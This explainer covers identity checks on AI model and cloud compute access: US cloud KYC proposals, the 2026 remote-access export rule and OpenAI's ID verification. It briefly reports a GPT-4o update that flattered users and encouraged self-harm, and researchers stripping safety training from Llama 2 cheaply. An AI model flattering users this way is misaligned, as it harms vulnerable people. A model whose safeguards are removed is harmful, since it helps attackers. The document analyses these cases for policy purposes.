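# Know-your-customer and verified-identity requirements for AI model access

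## What an identity check on AI use is and where it can be placed

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is, and what risk they pose, before and while serving them. It comes from banking, where governments require it to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. In AI, the customer may want to rent large amounts of computing power, or to use a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant) that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now ask some of their customers for a government ID or company records. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

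*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for international control over computing power, describes KYC as a check on both a client's identity and intent. A company can check either one without the other, and the term "KYC" covers at least five separate tasks.

### Five jobs under one name

Collecting an identity means recording what customers state about themselves. Cloud companies usually ask for an email address and a means of payment, according to comments summarized in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Anyone can quickly open a new email account, so a provider that asks for nothing more knows very little about the customer.

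Identity verification tests whether a person is who they claim to be, usually with a government document and a live photo. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into three steps. The checker first establishes whether the claimed details identify one real person, then whether the document is genuine and accurate, and finally whether the applicant is the person the government issued it to. A stolen passport passes the first two steps, which is why many checks end with a selfie. The result is always a degree of confidence, for which NIST defines three levels. At the highest, a trained agent must interact with the applicant during an on-site session and collect at least one biometric, such as a face image. The equivalent for organizations is business verification, in which the checker uses registration or tax records to test whether the organization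 exists and whether the applicant may act for it.

After verifying a customer's identity, a company must separately check the name against lists, such as sanctions lists or its own list of banned users, to find out whether the customer is barred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of banks, which have to exclude known scammers.

A passport doesn't show what its holder wants to do, so judging whether a customer's purpose is acceptable takes other evidence. The same paper gives the example of companies that make DNA to order. A US screening framework recommends that they confirm the buyer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community". NIST's guidelines explicitly exclude judgements about whether an applicant is suitable for a service.

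The last step is to monitor the account and compare what the customer does with what they said. Banks must do this for as long as the relationship lasts. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean copy of the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force's standard for banks, warns that a customer who poses little risk at the identification stage may still need close monitoring later. This warning also applies well to AI.

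Banks have to do nearly all of this, though they may do it more lightly where the risk is low. AI companies choose which parts to do. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company will use ID data only to confirm who someone is, which amounts to collecting and verifying. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* goes further for businesses, saying the company may also screen them for risk and ask what they intend to do. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to collect details from all customers but verify only foreign ones. A company can also monitor use without identifying anyone, since software can scan messages from users who never gave a name.

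### Four places to put a check

Marlpit Security is an invented firm whose eight employees in Lisbon break into clients' networks with the clients' permission and report the weak points. Its two founders each own half the company, and a freelancer in another country helps in busy months. The work is lawful, but much of it looks to an outsider like the early stages of a crime, so Marlpit is a good test of any identity check.

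Marlpit starts with infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting servers, storage and networks from a cloud company and running one's own software on them. Today the cloud company may hold only an email address and a card number. Under a rule like the one the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, a US provider would have to verify Marlpit as a foreign customer. It would also have to verify both founders, because the proposal covered anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a customer. The provider would still not know what software Marlpit runs, or that the freelancer logs in with a founder's password. It might not know about Marlpit at all if the firm rented its servers through a reseller, which buys computing power and sells it on.

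*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) also limited checks by size, proposing them only for customers who use very large amounts of computing power. It conceded that malicious actors would develop or use some models below the threshold, but argued that a lower one would burden the industry and produce more information than anyone could use. Marlpit's handful of servers would fall far below such a threshold, and so would a criminal's.

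Next, Marlpit builds a tool that sends a client's code to an AI model and returns a list of suspected flaws. The tool uses an API, the interface through which a developer's software sends requests to a company's model. Before it opens certain models or features, OpenAI may ask for business verification, identity verification or both. Suppose Marlpit has to do both, and one founder shows her ID. OpenAI has then checked the company and that founder, but not the other employees, the freelancer, or the clients who type into Marlpit's tool. If Marlpit had failed, it would have kept whatever access it already had, because this kind of check controls only access to models and features that the company can't yet use.

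Of the four places, consumer chat accounts have the loosest identity checks. The freelancer, at home, pastes an error message into a chatbot. In supported countries he can do that on ChatGPT without an account, according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*. Anthropic does request ID from some Claude users. A spokesperson described them as a small subset whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and who can use the ID to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page is somewhat broader and mentions ID prompts when users access certain capabilities and during routine integrity checks. Either way, most people chat unidentified, and the company monitors a flagged user before asking for a name, which reverses the usual order. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*,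 would accept anonymous use only for models deliberately kept weak, and would add identity and usage records as capability rises.

The fourth place is special permission for dangerous abilities, and it is the only one of the four where purpose is central to the decision. Ordinary models refuse some of Marlpit's work, such as writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs in which the model declines fewer sensitive requests from approved security workers. OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two access tiers. Blue is for defensive work. Red covers penetration testing, which is Marlpit's trade, and is open only to organizations, so the freelancer applying alone could get Blue at most. Daybreak applicants may have to explain their security capabilities and the work they want to do, and Anthropic also asks for a description of the security work.

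Even this check misses a good deal. OpenAI may verify an enterprise customer through a single organization-level intake, without looking at each employee, which leaves the customer largely responsible for enabling the permission for the right people. Marlpit may use Daybreak only on systems that it owns or has explicit authorization to test, and it may not pass the access on to clients, which rules out the code-checking tool. But these are promises about future conduct, and when Marlpit applies, OpenAI cannot confirm that a network Marlpit attacks next spring will belong to a consenting client. Checking this requires the fifth job, watching. Anthropic requires data retention from customers in its program partly for this reason, with some exceptions.

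The developer also has to ensure that only approved people use the access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, treats this as a separate task. After the developer has vetted and authorized a defender, the defender must log in securely every time, for example with a hardware key, and the developer may require fresh approval at intervals. Without the secure login, someone who stole a Marlpit password could use the access approved for Marlpit.

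### Why a downloaded model has no such place

In all four places, the customer has to use a machine that somebody else runs. That is not true of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The "weights" are the numbers that the model acquired in training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an API lets a developer apply KYC, monitor for misuse and enforce its rules, whereas nobody can centrally monitor copies on other people's computers.

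Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, either. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared.

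Users can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Anyone who does this gets reduced refusals without verifying their identity. Losing control over access matters even more for biological models, because those that work on DNA or protein sequences cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Their safety therefore depends mostly on controls outside the model, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review ranks control over access as the most consequential of these controls, because others, such as monitoring and revocation, work only while the developer still controls the model. Many biological AI tools are already available without any identity check. The *International AI Safety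 Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing ones, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

Two partial identity checks are still possible when a model can be downloaded. The developer can require a name before the download, but this checks only the first recipient, who can pass the file to anyone. People whose computers aren't powerful enough to run the model have to rent one, and the cloud company can know who they are, though it doesn't necessarily know which model they run.

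### Four ways a check could reduce misuse

An identity check can exclude known bad actors if the provider has a list with the right people on it and can verify applicants' identities well enough to match them to entries. It does not stop someone with a clean record, and it does little to stop someone who borrows the identity of a person with a clean record or buys a stolen one.

An identity check can deter people who fear being traced. To be deterred, would-be attackers must believe that the provider has their real name and can tie their activity to it, and that somebody will then act. An attacker whose own government would never prosecute has less to fear than Marlpit's freelancer. Some of those who wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security predicted that malicious hackers would be savvy enough to avoid verification altogether.

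An identity check can make bans harder to escape. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes foreign hackers who finish an attack and quickly move to replacement servers from US companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends KYC for AI partly because it allows a provider to cut off users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Recognizing a banned person who comes back is harder than closing the account. It requires a rule like OpenAI's, under which an individual can verify only one account or organization, and a lasting record of who has already verified. Companies also have to cooperate, since a person banned by one can otherwise sign up with another. These measures can shut out innocent people too. If the freelancer abuses Marlpit's account and OpenAI bans the firm, the founder who showed her ID may be unable to verify again.

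An identity check can also help investigators after a harmful act. They need usage logs to trace the act to an account and identity records to trace the account to a person, and both have to exist when the police ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that cloud companies keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. Investigators cannot trace a user through a reseller that never recorded its customers' names, and a stolen identity leads them to the victim of the theft. Identifying the person this way may prevent further harm, but it comes too late to protect the first target.

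Judging purpose contributes rather little to any of the four and is mainly useful for deciding whom to let in. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the extra identification and use-case information are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and that together with other safeguards they allow the company to offer riskier capabilities to more defenders. Marlpit's only reason to apply is to get those capabilities, because without the check it would have to use a model that refuses part of Marlpit's work.

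## Checking who rents computing power

The US government has come closest to making identity checks compulsory in cloud computing, where it has tried twice. The first attempt, which dates from 2021, would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it has never become binding. The second is a binding control on chip exports that took effect on November 19, 2026. It applies to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, and does not address hackers who rent a few servers.

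### How the cloud proposal stalled

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order does not mention AI. It responded to concerns that foreign hackers were switching between rented American servers and destroying evidence before US officials could obtain records through legal process.

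The order gave the Secretary 180 days to make a proposal, but the Department of Commerce took three years. In September 2021 it published a notice asking how such rules should work, which drew 21 comments. The department published the proposal on January 29, 2024. By then President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, in October 2023, which called for two more rules. Cloud companies would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and tell Commerce when a foreign person used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

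Commerce has not issued a final version, so no cloud company has to follow the proposal. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instructions on training reports and foreign resellers. Executive Order 13984, which he issued in 2021, still stands. It instructs Commerce to propose identity checks, record-keeping and a power to block particular foreign customers, so Commerce could finish the core of the rule under that order. The reports on training runs would need a new legal basis. It is less clear whether the reseller requirements would too, because the 2021 order also mentions verifying a "sub-lessee" of a cloud service, which a lawyer could read as a reseller's customer.

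### The proposal step by step

Each provider would have written a customer identification program (CIP), a procedure for collecting, verifying and keeping customers' identity details. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that drafted the proposal, set minimum requirements and let providers fit the rest to their services and customers. The duty would have covered any rented computing on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. It would also have covered proxy services, which relay a user's traffic, but not companies that only register domain names. Using a finished AI model through an API seems to fall outside the proposal, since the definition requires that the customer can run software that is "not predefined". On that reading, the duty would have applied to the servers rented by Marlpit Security, the invented Lisbon firm, but not to its calls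 to OpenAI's models.

The provider would first have had to sort foreign customers from American ones. The 2021 order defines a US person as a citizen, a permanent resident, an organization formed under US law (including its foreign branches) or anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is foreign, including Marlpit, but one of Marlpit's founders could open a personal account from a New York hotel room and count as a US person.

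To sort customers this way, the provider would have collected the same details from all of them: name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account. The 2021 order had also listed national identification numbers. The Bureau left them out because it thought that verifying them would be too burdensome and that providers could establish identity without them.

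Providers would then have had to verify only their foreign customers, which is the weakest point in the design. A hacker abroad who gives a Texas address, pays with a stolen American card and connects through a server in Dallas looks American, so the provider would have had no duty to verify them. The Bureau asked the public whether the details on its list would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. Verifying everyone would close the gap, but the 2021 order covers only foreign persons.

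To check a foreign customer's identity, the provider could have used documents, other evidence, or both. It might, for example, have compared the customer's stated details with a commercial database, as banks do. The procedure had to let the provider "form a reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. The provider didn't have to be certain, and it could decide how much evidence each kind of account needed. It could have accepted less from a customer renting one small server than from one renting a thousand chips, as long as its written risk assessment supported the difference. The Bureau considered pointing providers to NIST's identity guidelines but had not decided whether to do so.

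The same process would have applied to large owners, such as Marlpit's founders, and to anyone with "substantial control" of a company, which could include a manager who owns no shares. The Bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean. If Marlpit later took on a third partner with a quarter of the company, the provider would have had to identify that person too. The founders could not have avoided the check by forming a Delaware company, because although the company would be a US person, its foreign owners would still need verification.

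The CIP had to say when the provider would refuse to open an account for a customer whose identity it could not verify, when it would allow access under closer monitoring while it kept trying to verify them, and when it would close the account. It also had to offer a remedy to legitimate customers who failed the check and to people whose stolen details had been used to open an account. It was still undecided whether new customers should get any access before passing, which matters a good deal because hackers may need a server for only a few days.

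The two-year records would have had to describe the customer's evidence, the methods and results of the check, and how the provider resolved any important discrepancy. Only employees who needed the records would have been allowed to see them. The Bureau chose two years to give law enforcement time to request the records after an account came under suspicion.

Each year, the provider would have certified to Commerce that it had updated its CIP for new threats and services and that the program complied with the rule. The certification would also have stated how many times in the previous year the provider could not verify a foreign customer, and how it resolved each case. This would have given the government an industry-wide count of failed checks, which it lacks today, but not a count of impostors who passed. The Bureau left open whether providers would need audits and whether Commerce should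 approve each CIP.

Under the proposal, US resellers would have counted as providers, with the same duties, though they could have adopted the CIP of the company whose computing power they sold. US providers could have dealt with foreign resellers only if those resellers had an adequate CIP. They would have had to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's CIP within ten days of a request, and to end the relationship within 30 days if evidence showed that the reseller was not following its CIP or pointed to malicious activity. Foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies would not themselves have counted as US providers. A subsidiary in Ireland that sold access to its parent's servers to Marlpit might still have counted as a foreign reseller, but the Bureau did not say so outright.

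A provider could also have applied to exempt itself, a type of account or customer, or a particular foreign reseller. It would have had to show that it followed good security practices that deter abuse, and the Secretary would have consulted the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before deciding. Some commenters in 2021 opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions defeated the purpose. But exemptions have some merit, because a company that monitors its network closely may catch more hackers than one that collects passport scans and never reviews them.

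The last two parts of the proposal went beyond checking identity. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a sufficiently dangerous AI model would have had to report the customer's details and the training run. Knowledge included being aware of a high probability that this was happening and choosing not to look. Commerce would have published the technical conditions that made a model dangerous enough to require a report, and updated them as the technology changed. Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10^26 calculations for the whole training run, on a large enough cluster of machines.

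The other part was what the 2021 order calls special measures. If many people in a country used US cloud services for attacks, or offered them to people who did, the Secretary could prohibit or put conditions on accounts for foreign persons located there. The Secretary could do the same to a single foreign person with a record of such conduct. The factors to weigh included whether a country had a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence and, for a person, how much the services were used for legitimate business and whether a milder measure would be enough. A measure would have taken effect 30 days after publication. But the 2021 order forbids any special measure until 180 days after the identity rules become final, so the power has never been available.

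Companies that broke the rules would have faced civil penalties, or criminal ones if they did so knowingly.

### What the government thought it would cost

The impact analysis gives a wide range because the government did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The government counted about 25 core cloud providers at the low end and added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers at the high end, while conceding that most of those resellers probably did not resell cloud services.

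| Task | Cost per company | All companies, low estimate | All companies, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule (once) | $1,806 | $22,575 | $2,985,860 |
| Writing a CIP (once) | $9,440 | $188,800 | $17,341,280 |
| Checking new customers (yearly) | $3,894 to $38,940 | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP (yearly) | $4,872 to $39,624 | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying to Commerce (yearly) | $1,729 to $3,617 | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |

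The three yearly tasks add up to between about $210,000 and $151 million for the whole industry, before any work on foreign resellers.

The low figure is hard to believe. It is based on 20 companies each opening 100 accounts a year that need checking, or 2,000 in all, in an industry whose largest firms sell all over the world. Both figures are also based on each check taking about 20 minutes of a manager's time, at a cost of $39. That may be enough time to compare a document with a database, but not to trace the owners of a company registered in several countries. The high figure includes the cost of a program for more than 1,800 companies, most of which would never need one. The cost per account is more useful than either total for someone designing a check, and it would rise quickly if the check included judging the customer's purpose.

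### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a company based in China needed a license from the US government to buy advanced AI chips, but it could rent the same chips in another country without one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this difference to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014.

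The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Bureau issued it.

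The main provision is section 744.24, a new section of the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (these include China and Hong Kong). Because the parent's location counts, a Chinese company can't rent freely through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau decides license applications case by case.

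"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed in US export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that this threshold covers access at one data center or across linked ones. Data centers are linked if they are networked to work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting a single service between two linked data centers.

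The threshold is easier to judge in chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, using whichever number format gives the highest result. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so the 759th H100 crosses the line. The same arithmetic, with Nvidia's published speeds for an older chip and a newer one, gives this:

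| Nvidia chip | Speed × bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

This would be about 95 servers with eight H100s each, far too much computing for Marlpit but very little for a company building a leading AI model. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 759 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 calculations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. The 2026 threshold is therefore low enough to cover companies that train much smaller models, or that only run models for their users. This seems deliberate, because the Bureau says it is concerned about both training and running advanced models.

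It is less clear whether different customers' computing power should be added together when counting toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes computing power supplied to "companies" from the listed places, while Wiley describes it as supplied to "an entity". If a data center has ten Chinese customers, each renting 100 H100s, together they use 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold, but none of them comes close alone. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of adding up. Since the count is per data center or linked group, one customer could also apparently rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators without any of them exceeding the threshold.

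A data center may also need a license if its customers change. If it bought its chips for European customers and then began renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator would need a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which could matter to operators that thought they were following the 2009 opinion.

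A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

### Why an export control is a different kind of check

Under the 2026 rule, the Bureau requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership from the listed places. The 2024 proposal would have had them look for something different.

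Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud company would have verified the identities of Marlpit and both founders however few servers they rented, kept the results for investigators, and then served them as before. Under the 2026 rule, Marlpit could rent every chip in a data center without the operator checking the founders' identities. The operator would only need to know that neither Marlpit nor a parent company has its headquarters in a listed country. If a company in Shanghai bought Marlpit, the operator would need the US government's permission to serve it above the threshold, even if the same eight people still worked in Lisbon.

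The export rule requires a license based on the customer's corporate nationality and the quantity of computing power it rents. The rule doesn't identify the individual user, and apart from the exemption for recommender systems, it mostly ignores what the computing power is used for. That may be enough to slow a rival country's AI industry, which needs thousands of chips for months at a time. But it wouldn't hinder the hackers in the 2021 order, who need a few cheap servers for days and may well use no advanced chips.

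The 2026 rule also has a different legal basis. It attaches conditions to the chips rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. Those conditions follow the chips wherever they go, so the rule can apply to a data center in a third country. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the Bureau's older position on the cloud without entirely overturning it.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by amending US export control law so that Commerce could regulate remote access to controlled technology directly, without tying a rule about renting to the export of a chip. The bill would not itself require anyone to verify customers. The House of Representatives has passed it, but it is not law. Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted on November 12 that the bill or something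 like it would move forward. They favor some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones would damage US interests. On December 4, after the new rule had come out, Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues (2026), in *No Red Flags*, still listed the bill among upcoming legislation.

### The case for checking and the objections to it

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the fullest case for identity checks at this level in their 2023 proposal for compute providers, which limited checks to very large customers. They argue that rented computing is easier to control precisely than sold chips, because a provider can limit how much a customer rents and cut the customer off at any time, while a chip can't be taken back once it has left the country. Records of the largest customers would also give a government early warning of powerful models that it might otherwise learn about only on release.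 They wanted the government to design the scheme with the industry, adjust the threshold as technology improved, and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds, asked for something similar in May 2023. Its paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* extended the banks' phrase "know your customer" to knowing one's cloud, customers and content. Microsoft would have to do such checks itself, so its support is some evidence that they are feasible. It is weaker evidence that smaller competitors could afford them, since Microsoft can spread the cost over far more customers.

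The Bureau also argues that when hackers keep changing servers and nobody knows who rented them, officials have trouble identifying the victims, and so can't warn them or help them defend their networks. Rental records could help officials find victims even if the records deter nobody and lead to no arrest, provided investigators can use them to trace the hackers' other activity. Even a false name may be useful if it appears on several accounts.

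However, companies fear losing foreign business. Some commenters in 2021 predicted that the mere threat of special measures would drive customers to clouds headquartered outside the United States. To address this concern, the proposal required the Secretary to consider the competitive harm before choosing a measure and allowed well-run providers to seek exemptions. Egan and Heim recommend an international agreement, which would leave customers with fewer unchecked clouds to move to. Their reasoning is sound, but no such agreement exists, and until one does, the first country to impose checks bears the loss.

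Companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business after the November export rule, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. The summary also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. This shows how quickly investors react when a large customer may become illegal to serve, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a cloud company asked a Portuguese firm for its registration papers. Some of the lost business is also presumably business the rule was meant to stop.

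Compliance costs burden small firms most. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers in the government's high estimate have 500 employees or fewer. Letting resellers adopt a larger provider's CIP saves them the work of writing one, but they would still have to check their own customers. Hackers may prefer small resellers because these firms have the least experience with false documents.

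The most serious objection is that customers could evade the checks, most obviously by renting through resellers. Both executive orders also single out foreign resellers as a problem. The 2024 proposal would have made US providers answerable for their foreign resellers, and a reseller that ignored its duties would have faced the 30-day deadline. But a US provider may never learn who its reseller's customers are, and it would have had to act only after receiving evidence. Commerce admitted in its impact analysis that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers had that information. The yearly certifications would have begun to provide it, which is an argument for starting with a duty to report resellers even if the rest of the proposal never returns.

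A company that can no longer rent chips abroad may try to evade the 2026 rule by obtaining them at home. Patel and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China despite the export controls. The operator of a data center in China that runs on smuggled chips has no reason to ask the US government for a license, and no American company can check the operator's customers.

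## Verifying developers and individual users

Most people who use advanced AI send requests to a model run by OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer instead of renting chips themselves, so the developer can decide what proof of identity to require. OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government ID in April 2025, and Anthropic began asking some Claude users a year later.

### From the prompt to the decision

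Developers usually encounter a verification requirement when they request a feature reserved for verified organizations, such as summaries of a model's reasoning. In *How to extract GPT-5 reasoning summaries with @langchain/openai?*, a thread on a programmers' forum, a developer quotes the resulting error: "Your organization must be verified to generate reasoning summaries." A link leads to the settings page where verification starts.

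One of Marlpit's founders clicks the link. The check runs through Persona, a San Francisco company that verifies identities for other businesses. Anthropic also uses Persona, and Fortune (2026) names the scooter company Lime and the game platform Roblox among Persona's other clients.

The founder first photographs her ID. OpenAI accepts passports, driver's licenses, national and state ID cards, residence permits and employment authorization cards. The document must be unexpired and show her full name, date of birth and an unobstructed portrait. She must use the physical original, not a scan, a screenshot or a driver's license stored on her phone. Anthropic's rules are much the same. They make sense because a forger can edit a scan in minutes, while a real card has holograms and surface details that are harder to fake. But honest people also break them by mistake. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*,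 a paying ChatGPT user blames a rejection on having photographed an ID on a screen, not knowing this would fail.

Next she may have to take a live selfie, perhaps turning her head or blinking on request. Software converts the faces in the selfie and on the card into lists of numbers, called templates, and calculates how similar they are. A score above a set threshold counts as a match. Raising the threshold stops more look-alikes but also rejects more people whose card photo is ten years old.

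After a user passes OpenAI's identity check, the new access can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, according to OpenAI's error message. If the user fails, OpenAI will not manually override the result or explain it in detail, and whether the user can retry or appeal depends on the check. Anthropic allows several attempts, then offers a form for requesting a review.

AI companies differ in how much access they have to the data users submit for verification. Anthropic's staff can view a user's ID and selfie on Persona's systems when they need to, but the company says it doesn't copy or store the images. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age from age checks, and Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days.

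OpenAI makes no such promise on its help page for organization verification. In *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a user of the company's forum points to Persona's technical documentation, which describes how clients can retrieve a government ID check. This suggests that OpenAI could obtain the details, but doesn't show that it does. Anyone designing a check should specify in the contract what the verifier will return, since this can range from the whole record to a yes or no.

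### What a live selfie proves

The movements are part of a liveness test, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera at that moment. Without it, an applicant could hold up a printed photo of the ID's owner. Only the comparison with the ID photo links the face to a name, and that link is no more reliable than the document. If Marlpit's freelancer put his own portrait on a convincing fake card, he would pass the liveness test and his selfie would match.

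AI has also made the test harder to run, because software can now generate a moving face that blinks on request and send it to the app in place of the camera's video. The verifier therefore also has to check where the video comes from.

Matching a live face to a genuine ID doesn't show that the person is acting freely or will be the one using the account. A student paid $20 to complete the check for a stranger would pass, because the student is alive and matches the ID. Veriff's *Presence Verification* (2026) advertises a test of whether a person is physically present and "engaging without external influence". Veriff competes with Persona and has a commercial interest in promoting this test, but there would be little demand for it if ordinary liveness tests already established both things. Any such test also covers only a few seconds, so someone may pass honestly and sell their login the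 next day.

### OpenAI's organization verification

When OpenAI introduced the check, it called the new status "Verified Organization", although the check verified a person's identity. According to *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025), a developer needed a government ID from one of more than 200 supported countries, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Some organizations were not eligible.

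OpenAI explained that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* suggests that the company also wanted to stop others from copying its models. OpenAI had reportedly investigated whether a group linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data through the API in late 2024, possibly to train its own models.

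OpenAI's current check has two parts, business verification and identity verification. Business verification covers the organization's legal name, address and activities. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the organization. Businesses that only want to advertise with OpenAI need just this part. Identity verification is the ID and selfie check that Marlpit's founder went through. Approval for one product doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

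OpenAI has also tightened the limit on reuse. Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, still described the 90-day rule on June 18. By August 10, OpenAI allowed an individual to verify only one account or organization, and named no period after which they could verify another. Under the old rule, one person could verify about four organizations a year. A dealer who wanted 100 verified accounts to sell could therefore get them in a year with about 25 willing people, but now needs 100. The new rule also affects consultants who set up accounts for several clients and founders who start a second company.

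Phone numbers are a much weaker limit. OpenAI lets a person use the same number to create the first API key on up to three accounts, and anyone can buy more numbers.

Most of the information below on which models and features have required verification comes from *FAQ: Getting started with the OpenAI API*, a guide that a critical user posted on OpenAI's developer forum. The entry on o3 comes from *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, a thread that quotes OpenAI's help page. The requirements date from different times, and some may no longer apply.

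| Model or feature | What required verification |
|---|---|
| o3 and o3-pro | Access for customers in the lower usage tiers (1 to 3) |
| GPT-5 | Access for new accounts |
| GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini | Streaming, which shows an answer as the model writes it |
| Reasoning models | Summaries of the model's reasoning |
| o4-mini | Fine-tuning, or further training on the customer's own data |
| GPT Image models | Access for some developers |
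| Sora 2 | Access to the video generator through the API |
| Agent Builder | Use of OpenAI's tool for building agents |

The image requirement has lasted longest. When OpenAI launched gpt-image-1, it warned some developers that they might need to verify. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Image generation* still had a similar warning for newer image models, with responsible use as the reason.

Few of these items are dangerous in the way that help with a biological weapon would be. Concern about rivals copying the model better explains why some of them require verification. A summary of how a strong model worked through a problem is useful for training a rival model, and a company collecting such summaries in bulk would want many accounts. This concern explains the restriction on streaming less well, and OpenAI may have wanted to keep unverified users from seeing an answer before its filters had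 reviewed all of it.

For o3, OpenAI accepted a payment history in place of an ID. Most customers in tiers 4 and 5 already had access, and customers reach higher tiers by paying more in total and waiting. This spares established customers the ID check, but a patient, well-funded attacker could also avoid it.

Verification also covers only the company that holds the account. Make, which sells software for connecting apps and AI models, told customers whose agents used OpenAI's reasoning models to verify their organizations or change models. Those who used Make's own AI service could switch to GPT-5 without verifying. In that case, Make is OpenAI's customer, and OpenAI depends on Make to know who is behind the requests, as a cloud company depends on its resellers.

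### Anthropic's checks

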